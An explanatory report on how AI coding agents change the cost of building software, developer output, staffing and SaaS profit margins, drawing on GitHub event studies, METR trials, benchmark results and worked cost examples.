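# What AI agents do to the cost, jobs and profits of making software

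## What is the argument about AI agents and the price of software?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps. It reads the existing code, writes a change, runs it, finds the errors and tries again. These agents now write much of the world's new code, and companies have begun to give them some of the surrounding work, such as drafting specifications and testing. Many investors and some economists therefore expect software to become cheap to build, so that software companies need fewer people and anyone can copy anyone else's product. Competition would then take away the profits that have made the industry attractive.

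### How people make software

Making software starts with deciding what it should do. In most companies a product manager does this by talking to customers, choosing which problems to solve and writing down what the software must do about them. A designer works out what users will see and how they will move from one step to the next. The industry calls these jobs the product roles, and the people in them decide what to build and later judge whether it works for users.

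Developers, also called software engineers, write the code, and their routine varies little from firm to firm. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes this routine on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss their code. Someone describes a task in a note called an issue. A developer takes on the task, makes the change in a separate copy of the code, and saves the work as a series of small labelled bundles called commits. When the change is ready, the developer opens a pull request, asking colleagues to review it. They ask for corrections and eventually merge the change into the main version. Users get the change when the team next packages the main version as a release, which it does every so often.

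Software still needs work after its release. Somebody has to fix the faults users report and the security holes attackers find, adapt the product when connected programs change without warning, and keep the servers running at night. *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?*, a commentary in the business school INSEAD's publication INSEAD Knowledge, puts writing code at 10 per cent of the job and maintaining, scaling and debugging it at 90 per cent. These figures aren't based on measurements, and the split must differ a lot between products. Still, a tool that only made typing code faster would leave most of this work to be done.

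### Why software has been so profitable

Economists separate a product's fixed cost, which a company must pay once however many customers it has, from its marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. For software, the fixed cost is high because it includes paying all the people described above, and the marginal cost is close to zero because copying a program costs almost nothing.

Most business software is now sold as software as a service, or SaaS. The vendor runs the program on its own servers and customers subscribe to use it, usually paying for one licence, or "seat", per user.

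In an invented example, a firm spends $10 million building a scheduling program, then $2,000 a year on servers and support for each client company. A client with 50 users pays $200 a year for each, or $10,000. That leaves the firm $8,000 a year per client after direct costs, or 80 per cent of revenue, which is its gross margin. With 1,000 clients, and ignoring the cost of salespeople and upkeep, the firm earns back its $10 million in 15 months, and the $8,000 a year from each client is profit after that.

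A rival that can hope for only 100 clients would need twelve and a half years to recover the same $10 million at the same price, so it stays out of the market. The fixed cost is a burden on the firm that has already paid it, but it also discourages rivals from competing for that firm's customers.

Real margins are similar. *Taking stock of the SaaSpocalypse*, by Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, gives 70 to 90 per cent as the usual gross margin for SaaS. *The 3 forces quietly dismantling the business model* (Jacobides and Puntoni, 2026) argues that profits are also high because moving a company's records and habits to another system is painful, so customers keep paying whether or not they like the product. Investors call a lasting advantage like this a moat.

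Software with AI inside it already has a marginal cost that ordinary software never had. Each time a user asks such a product to do something, the vendor pays an inference cost, the cost of running the AI model. Model providers charge for this by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. Foundation Capital puts gross margins at the fastest-growing AI startups at around 25 per cent, and below zero at some. Paying for an agent to write the program, by contrast, is a fixed cost.

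### What the coding tools can do

Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot made popular from June 2022, suggests the next lines of code while the developer types. Synchronous agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code running on the developer's machine, write and edit code across a whole project while the developer watches and steers. Asynchronous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, work alone on an assigned task and submit a pull request for a person to review.

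The big change was that AI tools went from suggesting code to writing and running it themselves. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, define this change by who operates the computer. With autocomplete or a chatbot, the developer has to read each suggestion, insert it and run it. An agent opens the files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, while the developer specifies the job and checks the result. Quispe and Xu date the arrival of mass-market agents to between November 2024 and May 2025. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems reported on GitHub projects. The best model solved 1.96 per cent of them in late 2023. By May 2025 the best score was above 70 per cent, but on a version of the test that people had vetted, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

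The tools have improved a great deal since. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tests public models on skills relevant to AI research and development, much of which is programming. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November 2026 that those skills are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Test scores have two limits that matter for the economics. A test like SWE-bench needs a result that somebody can check, and a repaired fault is easier to check than a decision about what customers want. Also, when a model solves 70 per cent of the problems, somebody still has to find the 30 per cent it got wrong.

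### Four links that can fail separately

Getting from these tools to vanishing profits takes four steps.

1. Building gets cheap. Agents do in days what took a team months, so the fixed cost of a product falls. This fails if people still have to spend as long on reviewing, deciding and maintaining as they did before, and Demirer and colleagues do find that developers' releases have grown far less than their code.
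2. Companies replace staff. With agents doing the work, a firm needs fewer developers and fewer people in product roles. This fails if cheaper software leads companies to order so much more of it that the same people stay busy.
3. Rivals and customers build the same thing. Once the fixed cost has come down, it no longer keeps anyone out. This fails if what customers pay for lies mostly outside the code, in the vendor's data, say, or in its promise to answer the phone.
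4. Prices fall towards cost. Products become commoditised, which means so alike that buyers choose on price, and the markup (price minus marginal cost) shrinks. This fails if customers stay where they are because leaving is too much trouble.

Lower development costs would make it easier for rivals to enter the market. Suppose agents cut the cost of creating a program like the invented scheduling firm's from $10 million to $1 million. The rival with 100 clients would then recover its outlay in 15 months at the going price. It could charge $4,000 where the older firm charges $10,000 and still break even in five years. The older firm would face this competition even though its product was as good as before and its marginal cost had not changed.

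Job losses and lower profits don't necessarily go together. A firm can keep all its developers, have them build new features with agents, and still lose its profits to imitators. It can also lay off half its developers and make more money, provided nobody can imitate it. People who fear for jobs and people who fear for software companies often cite the same facts about agents, but their fears depend on different assumptions.

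### Citrini's scenario

The best-known strong version of the argument is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which was published on 22 February and circulated under the title "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crash. Citrini, a small investment research firm, labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction" and wrote at the end that some of it would certainly not come true. Software shares fell heavily in February, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) listed the memo among the possible causes of the market's dip in the days after it appeared.

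Citrini bases its fictional scenario on a claim about the present. It says that by late 2025, a competent developer using Claude Code or Codex could reproduce the core functions of a mid-sized SaaS product in weeks. The copy would miss unusual cases, but it would be good enough for an executive facing a $500,000 annual renewal to consider building the software in-house.

In the story, few customers have to do that. A procurement manager tells a vendor's salesperson about talks with OpenAI to replace the vendor's product altogether. The salesperson had expected a routine 5 per cent price rise, but they renew at a 30 per cent discount. Meanwhile, vendors use agents to copy one another's features, newcomers with no old costs to cover undercut them all, and a price war follows.

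Citrini then describes a second way for job losses to reduce software revenue, through licences priced per user, or "seat". In the story, clients of ServiceNow, a real company that sells workflow software, use AI to cut 15 per cent of their staff and cancel 15 per cent of their licences. ServiceNow loses this revenue even though nobody has copied its product at that point. It responds by cutting its own staff and spending the savings on more AI.

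The memo then moves on to mortgages, private credit and an unemployment rate of 10.2 per cent. Those later chapters depend on how the whole economy responds to layoffs, and the software chapter could be right even if they are wrong. Daly fairly points out in *The Convergence Problem* that the scenario's force comes from stacking its claims in sequence, not from any one of them. Adding claims also makes the scenario less likely. Someone who gives each of the four links above an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41 per cent.

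The most common reply is that the scenario leaves out the frictions in real markets. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. By Daly's account, the rebuttal stressed slow adoption, limited infrastructure and the difficulty of fitting new systems into old organisations. INSEAD Knowledge adds that companies buy software partly to pass on risk, since a vendor spreads the cost of security and compliance over thousands of customers, who can sue it when data leaks.

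That last objection holds against customers who would build their own software, but it is weaker against a rival vendor, who can offer the same certificates and contract at a lower price. INSEAD Knowledge also grants that a customer's threat to leave affects the vendor even if the customer stays, as happens in Citrini's renewal story.

### A saving that rivals can copy

Suppose the scheduling firm spends $3 million a year on developers and product staff, and agents let it do the same work for $1 million. If no other firm could do this, it would keep the $2 million as extra profit every year. But the firm rents its agent from a company that will rent it to anyone. A rival of the same size makes the same cut and lowers its price by $1,000 to win clients. The scheduling firm matches that price, and the two keep undercutting each other until they have passed on the whole saving. Each client then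 pays $8,000 instead of $10,000, and the firm makes the same profit as before, with fewer staff.

Foundation Capital is enthusiastic about AI agents but gives startup founders much the same warning: "if you can do 10x what you thought, so can everyone else." Daly also expects products to become more alike. Companies that use the same few models, aim at the same measurable targets and adjust at the same speed will tend to build similar features, leaving buyers little to compare except price. Daly expects this convergence to be weakest in brand, distribution and private data, which competitors can't rent by the month. In the example, the scheduling firm keeps some of its $2 million only if an advantage of this kind makes its clients hesitate before taking the rival's $1,000 offer.

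## How much more software do developers produce with AI agents?

The scheduling firm in the last example cut its development bill by two-thirds and got the same work done. Whether a real firm could do that depends on how much finished software its developers produce with AI agents. The amount of code they write is a poor measure of this. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that AI tools together multiplied the lines of code these developers changed by about 17, but raised the number of releases by about 30 per cent.

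### Matching adopters with their peers

A simple comparison of developers who use agents with those who don't would be misleading. Developers tend to try a new tool when they are starting a burst of work, so their output would have gone up anyway. By 2025, many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private projects, where researchers couldn't see it.

Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study to deal with both problems. They paired each adopter with a developer from one year earlier who had never visibly adopted the tool, had a similar record over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request at the same point in the calendar. They then lined up the pairs by week of adoption and tracked how the gap between the two developers changed over the next 30 weeks. The adoption dates came from Microsoft's confidential Copilot records and, for Claude Code and Codex, from traces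 the tools leave in public projects, such as a configuration file called CLAUDE.md.

Several checks support the method. Before adoption, the two people in each pair followed the same trend. The analysis also covered two tools without AI. Adopting GitHub Pro, a paid GitHub plan, came with a burst of activity that faded to nothing. Adopting Docker, which packages programs to run on any computer, came with a lasting 23 per cent rise in commits, some of which may be a real benefit. The lasting rise was 109 per cent for synchronous agents, which a developer supervises live. If the whole Docker effect came from busy people adopting tools, the same bias would account for about a fifth of the rise for synchronous agents. The estimate for autocomplete, 36 per cent, is somewhat above the 26 per cent that earlier field experiments found.

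The averages can still mislead, because they give each developer's percentage change equal weight, however little that person produced before. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55 per cent, but their combined output rises only 11 per cent. With synchronous agents, the least active quarter of developers gained most. Their commits rose by 217 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the most active quarter. A company's full-time staff are probably more like the most active quarter.

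The study also covers only public projects. When checked against GitHub's internal records for November 2025, its method had identified 24 per cent of the people using asynchronous agents, which work alone on an assigned task. Much commercial software sits in private repositories, so the results for companies could be higher or lower.

### From lines of code to releases

The table shows the percentage increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A project here is a GitHub repository, which holds one piece of software and its history.

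| Output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | about 1,630 |
| Files touched | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 180 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 150 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 50 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured | 30 |

The cumulative increase in commits is roughly 40 per cent after the first generation of tools, 140 per cent after the second and 180 per cent after the third. These totals are sums of separate estimates. They do not track one group of developers through all three generations, since the autocomplete users adopted Copilot in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025.

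Agents write wordier code than people do, which may explain part of the very large increase in lines of code, but not the increase in commits and pull requests. The average commit did not shrink after adoption, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The figure for releases is the weakest in the table, and there are good reasons to think it is too low. It leaves out asynchronous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. It also had to leave out the majority of developers, who had no release in the weeks before adoption, so it misses anyone who shipped a first product thanks to an agent. And because it ignores the size of releases, it misses the gain when a team keeps to a monthly schedule but puts more into each release.

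The 20 per cent figure for synchronous agents combines very different results. Releases rose by 29 per cent among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of Codex or Copilot's synchronous agent. Output has also grown faster than use in app stores, where new apps have multiplied but total use of new apps has not grown.

### Why the extra code gets stuck

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking numbers to weak links, meaning that the slowest necessary step limits total output however fast the other steps become. They model software production as six layers, one for each row of the table. In the bottom layer, the amount of code depends only on the effort spent writing it. Each higher layer combines the output of the layer below with new effort. For instance, turning commits into a pull request takes the commits plus somebody's time to check that they belong together.

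AI can help a person get more done at a layer of the work, as autocomplete does, or it can produce the output itself and leave a person to review it. In the second case, the usable output is what the agent produces or what the reviewer has time to check, whichever is smaller. If an agent produces 50 changes and a developer can check five an hour, two hours of review yield ten usable changes, even if the other 40 are good.

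Now suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by A, while people's effort at the next layer stays as it was. The next layer's output then grows by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The first parameter, θ (theta), measures how heavily a layer depends on input from the layer below. With θ at 0.75, the first extra 1 per cent of code gives 0.75 per cent more output at the next layer. The second, σ (sigma), is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is well above 1, large amounts of code can mostly substitute for careful review. When σ is near zero, code and review are needed in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines, so extra code adds little without more review.

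The paper fits θ and σ to the autocomplete column, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit is θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines, and 3.28 to the power −3 is 0.028. Multiplying by 0.75 and adding 0.25 gives 0.271, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.54. The formula therefore predicts 54 per cent more files, and the measured rise was 51 per cent. Feeding each result back into the formula gives rises of 30 per cent for commits, 19 for pull requests, 13 for projects and 9 for releases. The measured figures were 36, 11, 14 and 10. The fit is decent, but fitting two parameters to five data points is not a severe test, and the paper describes its evidence as only suggestive.

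If code becomes unlimited, A^ρ falls to zero and the factor becomes (1 − θ)^(−1/3). With θ = 0.5 that is 1.26, so the next layer's output rises by only 26 per cent. With θ = 0.9 it is 2.15, a rise of 115 per cent. Each further layer reduces the remaining gain. At the fitted θ of 0.75, unlimited code would raise releases, five steps up, by about 9 per cent, which is roughly what autocomplete users had already achieved in 2022.

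Synchronous agents raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice that ceiling. If the model is roughly right, agents must be doing useful work beyond writing code, for example by bundling changes and summarising them for reviewers. The figures for asynchronous agents fit this explanation. Gains usually shrink between commits and pull requests, but these agents raised commits by 34 per cent and pull requests by 72 per cent, because they open pull requests themselves.

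### If nobody had to check

In this model, a layer is fully automated when an agent's output counts without anyone reviewing it. The reviewer's time then no longer limits output at that layer, and the limit moves up to the next layer that needs a person. If agents could submit unlimited pull requests but people still decided what to merge and when to release, the fitted values imply that releases would rise by at most 32 per cent. If agents also did the merging and only the release needed a person, the ceiling would be 59 per cent. The ceiling disappears only when no step needs a person, so automating the last human step would matter more than automating all the steps before it.

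These ceilings are probably too low, because the formula holds people's effort at the later layers fixed. Developers who no longer type code can spend that time reviewing. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they made the assumption because the full problem has no neat solution. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that puts writing and testing code at 25 to 35 per cent of the work. If agents took over all of that and developers spread the freed hours over everything else, output would rise by between a third and a half. That is more than the layered model allows, but far less than 17-fold. The estimate also assumes that people can review an agent's change as quickly as a colleague's.

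In June 2025 Faros AI, a company that analyses engineering data, measured more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, and the requests were 154 per cent larger. Review time rose by 91 per cent, and the usual measures of delivery did not change. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, treats slow review as one of the main reasons why individual gains fail to reach the organisation. It argues more broadly that vague specifications hold teams back more than weak models do. If so, work would also be held up before coding begins, and faster review would solve only part of the problem.

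DORA, Google's research programme on how teams deliver software, linked AI adoption to slightly slower delivery in its 2024 report and to faster delivery in its 2025 report. Both reports also linked AI adoption to less stable software. None of these team-level figures comes from an experiment, so heavy users of AI may differ from other teams in ways that nobody measured.

### The trial that developers no longer wanted to join

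A randomised trial avoids that problem, because chance decides when developers can use AI. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

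That result is now out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to shorten the work, by 18 per cent for the original developers and 4 per cent for the new ones. The intervals for the change in working time, −38 to +9 per cent and −15 to +9 per cent, both include a slowdown.

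METR warned readers not to rely on these numbers, because agents had made the experiment hard to run. Many developers refused to join if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken.

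Most of these problems exclude the tasks and developers that would gain most from AI, so METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It is also considering assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment, though this would make recruitment even harder.

*Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, from VibecodedThis, reproduces a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable. Such answers deserve little weight, because developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. The refusals to work without AI are better evidence, since people gave up paid work to keep their agents. But they might have done so because agents make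 the work more pleasant, even if not faster.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Review would take less time if agents' code were reliably good. Many older benchmarks checked only whether the code passed its tests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a stricter benchmark, which measures whether a project's maintainers would merge the change. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria cover correctness, the quality of the tests, style, and whether the change sticks to what it was supposed to do.

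Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks than the previous version. Its model solutions change 67 per cent more files, in codebases 25 per cent bigger. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and the rest earn points on a weighted scale. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8, down from 54.6 and 53.3 on the previous version. These are average scores, not the share of changes that maintainers would accept. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of agents, but it says models still struggle to work out what a user wants, respect unwritten constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change.

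Long-term effects are the hardest to catch in review. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), cited by Demirer and colleagues, links the AI coding tool Cursor to faster work in the short term and more complex code in the long term. Complex code takes longer to understand and change, so a project that speeds up this quarter may lose some of that gain next year. An event study that stops after 30 weeks would measure the gain but miss most of the later slowdown.

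Other evidence on quality is mixed. Farrag reports a GitHub trial from 2024 in which 202 developers wrote code that was a few per cent more readable and reliable with AI, while that year's DORA report linked a 25-point rise in AI adoption to a 7.2 per cent fall in delivery stability. Both can be true, because well-written functions can still fit together badly. The evidence on security looks worse. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks and found a serious type of vulnerability in 45 per cent of the results. However, Veracode sells security testing, so it gains from alarming results, and the models it tested are older than today's best.

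### Have stronger agents loosened the bottleneck?

The main objection to the 30 per cent figure is that it is old. The developers in the GitHub study adopted their tools by December 2025, before today's strongest agents came out. In the same study, Demirer and colleagues looked separately at people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks. Its effect on their commits held steady through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply once Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Better models seem to have driven the increase, since practice alone would have raised commits more gradually. But the study doesn't show a matching increase in releases.

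Agents can also handle much longer jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR's staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On METR's original chart, it doubled about every four months. In November METR added tasks that take people far longer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

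The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Real work is also messier than the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

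For the weak-link argument, the kind of task matters more than its length. METR measures its horizons on tasks whose answers can be checked, whereas deciding whether to merge a change or what to build next takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Longer horizons may even give reviewers more work, because a change that would have taken a person three days is a lot to read.

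Some teams avoid that load by designing their work around agents from the start. OpenAI described one such team in February 2026, and the newsletter *The AI-Native Split* recounts the details. Three to seven engineers spent five months on an internal test product of about a million lines and wrote none of the code by hand. Codex agents produced and merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the team estimated that the work took a tenth of the usual time. That estimate is the team's own, and a new internal product has no old code to work around and no paying customers. Established firms can still borrow part of the method. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to use smaller teams, move effort to merging, releasing and maintenance, and use AI to reduce the bureaucracy around approvals.

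Anthropic, which builds some of the strongest agents and uses them throughout its own work, has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Yet METR estimates that AI is roughly doubling the speed of the company's progress, according to Newsroom America. Progress needn't rise as much as code, because AI research also depends on computing power, which extra code can't replace. METR's estimate is uncertain. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, a doubling is well above the 30 per cent on GitHub.

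## How far does the cost of building software fall?

Martin Alderson, who has built software for nearly 20 years, argued in December 2025 that agents had cut the labour cost of development by 90 per cent. His example is a web application that a company's staff use to manage records, with the structure of the data already partly worked out. A small team used to spend about a month setting up automated builds, writing the core services, adding many similar pages for viewing and editing records, and writing tests. Alderson thinks an agent can do nearly all of this in a few hours.

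The example contains two different savings. The project's length falls by only 75 per cent, from a month to a week, because the thinking takes as long as before. The price falls by the full 90 per cent, from a $50,000 agency quote to $5,000 for one good developer with AI tools. Both can be right if the team shrinks too. Three people working for a month put in about 13 person-weeks, and one person working for a week puts in one. Some of that saving comes from meetings and handoffs that a lone developer doesn't need. But Alderson made up both prices to illustrate a point about demand, so they aren't evidence of what anyone paid.

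### What software costs over its life

Alderson's sum stops when the tool ships, and its owner goes on paying after that. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, write the cost of building and running a tool for T months as

B + V + M + Σ(h + m) + λF.

B is the cost of implementing the tool, V is the cost of verifying that it works, and M is the cost of moving over from the old system. Hosting costs h a month and maintenance costs m a month, and λF is the expected cost of failures. The paper doesn't estimate any of these terms. It predicts that better agents will lower B, but leaves open whether V, m and F will fall as well.

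The table gives a similar breakdown for an invented internal tool that costs $100,000 over five years. It lists specification and security separately because people often forget them. The third column shows the breakdown if agents make coding ten times cheaper. The last shows it if they also do the same for review, security checks and maintenance.

| Cost over five years, in $ thousands | Before agents | Agents write the code | Agents also review, secure and maintain it |
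|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coding, including tests | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Review | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Security checks | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Maintenance | 35 | 35 | 3.5 |
| Hosting | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Failures | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Inference for the agents | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 33 |

A simple rule gives nearly the same totals. If the work that agents take over made up a share s of the total cost, and that work becomes k times cheaper, the remaining cost is

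(1 − s) + s/k.

With k = 10 and s = 0.3, the remaining cost is 0.7 + 0.03, or 73 per cent of the original. With s = 0.8, it is 0.2 + 0.08, or 28 per cent. The table's totals are slightly higher because they include inference as a separate cost.

If coding became free, s/k would fall to zero and the owner would still pay 1 − s of the original cost. A 90 per cent cut therefore requires agents to take over at least 90 per cent of the cost, even if the agents themselves cost nothing. If agents make their part ten times cheaper, they have to take over the whole cost to reach that cut. The rule assumes that the firm makes the same software as before, so it doesn't account for the weak links that limit how much more a team can release.

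### How large is the automated share?

Farrag estimates that writing and testing code makes up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of development work, the same range Bain gives. Review, working out requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation take up the rest. If writing and testing became ten times cheaper, development would still cost 69 to 78 per cent of what it does now. There is much less evidence on the cost of software over its lifetime. INSEAD Knowledge's rough split puts writing code at 10 per cent of that cost, so making it ten times cheaper would leave 91 per cent.

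These figures count only the writing and testing of code, and agents now do some of the debugging and documentation too. Measured savings give a minimum for s, because a saving can't be larger than the share of work that agents took over. Farrag's review includes a case study of a new pension website that took 22 person-days with AI instead of 75. That is a saving of 71 per cent, so s was at least 0.71, and about 0.8 if the automated work took a tenth of the effort. This was a single project from 2024, and the count covers only development, not later upkeep.

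METR's second trial suggests a much lower minimum for s. Its original developers, working on projects they knew well, saved about 18 per cent of their time, which implies that s was at least 0.18. The true value for such projects could be well above that, but nobody has measured it over a product's whole life.

The total cost depends heavily on who does the maintenance. In the invented example, making maintenance ten times cheaper, with everything else as in the third column, would lower the total from $75,000 to about $44,000. Alderson expects a saving of this kind because agents can explain code whose authors left years ago, find the fault and suggest a repair. He would rather take over a project that a good engineer built with an agent than one from a mediocre contractor. However, the Cursor study found lasting complexity, which is evidence against such a saving.

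People also still have to guide agents. When OpenAI studied its own researchers' use of agents, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

### The falling price of a fixed result

The cost of building software also includes the agent's fee, which has dropped quickly for a given quality of work. Malo and colleagues tracked the lowest cost of solving at least 60 per cent of the tasks on Aider, a coding benchmark. It fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 by August 2025, a 39-fold drop.

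Few prices fall that fast for long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. It fell about 13-fold a year. For example, the price of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Prices fall by 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reaches a score, but by 32 per cent a quarter two years later, probably because AI companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it. That may explain part of the Aider figure.

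None of Epoch AI's five benchmarks tests coding. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) includes one that does, SWE-bench Verified, and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The paper had only 21 prices for that test, so its estimate for coding is rough. It attributes about a 3-fold fall each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

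A firm that is content with last year's quality can therefore pay very little for inference. But this hardly changes the total cost while people do most of the work. In the third column of the table, a 13-fold fall in the price of inference would cut that bill from $2,000 to about $150, saving the owner about 2.5 per cent of the total.

### Why the bills still go up

Most firms replace last year's model with a newer one. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the newest and best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they are bigger and reason for longer before they answer.

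A single agent task also uses 10 to 50 times as many tokens as a basic chat prompt, according to MIT Technology Review, as reported in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026). The customer pays for the tokens used in every round of planning, testing and fixing errors.

Dolezal (2026), in *Your coding agent budget pays for context, not code*, reports that code made up about 26 per cent of the cost of using agents on a sample of real engineering tasks, and as little as 2 per cent in some sessions. About half the money went on planning and gathering information before the agent had written anything. Dosu, which ran the test, sells a product that supplies agents with such information, so it has an interest in this result.

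Users have meanwhile given agents longer jobs, and more of them at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of OpenAI's Codex in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Each week, more than 10 per cent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point. By June, according to OpenAI, the top 1 per cent of its own daily users were regularly getting more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running several agents in parallel.

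If a job becomes 13 times cheaper and a firm orders 50 times as many, its bill nearly quadruples. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued OpenAI researchers' growing use of agents at the prices outside customers pay. Doubling every month would multiply spending about 4,000 times in a year, so growth at that pace has to end soon.

### Agents compared with salaries

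A few companies already spend more on agents per employee than some developers earn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use at more than $600 a day in mid-August, and the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. These figures use list prices, and OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models.

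Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at the chip company Nvidia who leads a deep learning team, told Axios that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*). A research team's computing bill may well cover both experiments and coding agents. In March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary.

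Uber is closer to an ordinary software company. It had used up its 2026 AI budget by April, after its engineers took up Claude Code. A senior executive then said that the productivity gains weren't clear enough to justify the cost, and Uber capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, according to Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*. The same article cites Ramp data that put spending by the heaviest corporate users of AI at around $7,500 a month per employee.

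Such spending is rare. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, estimates in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* that the top 1 per cent of companies spend $89,000 a year on AI per engineer and the median company spends $137. He compares this with $224,000 for a senior engineer, including the costs an employer pays on top of salary. The table uses $224,000 for everyone, although the people in it have different jobs and OpenAI's researchers surely cost more.

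| Who | AI spending per person a year | Share of $224,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median company (Tunguz) | $137 | under 0.1% |
| Uber's cap (Landymore) | $18,000 | 8% |
| Top 1% of companies (Tunguz) | $89,000 | 40% |
| Median OpenAI researcher (OpenAI) | over $150,000 | over 67% |
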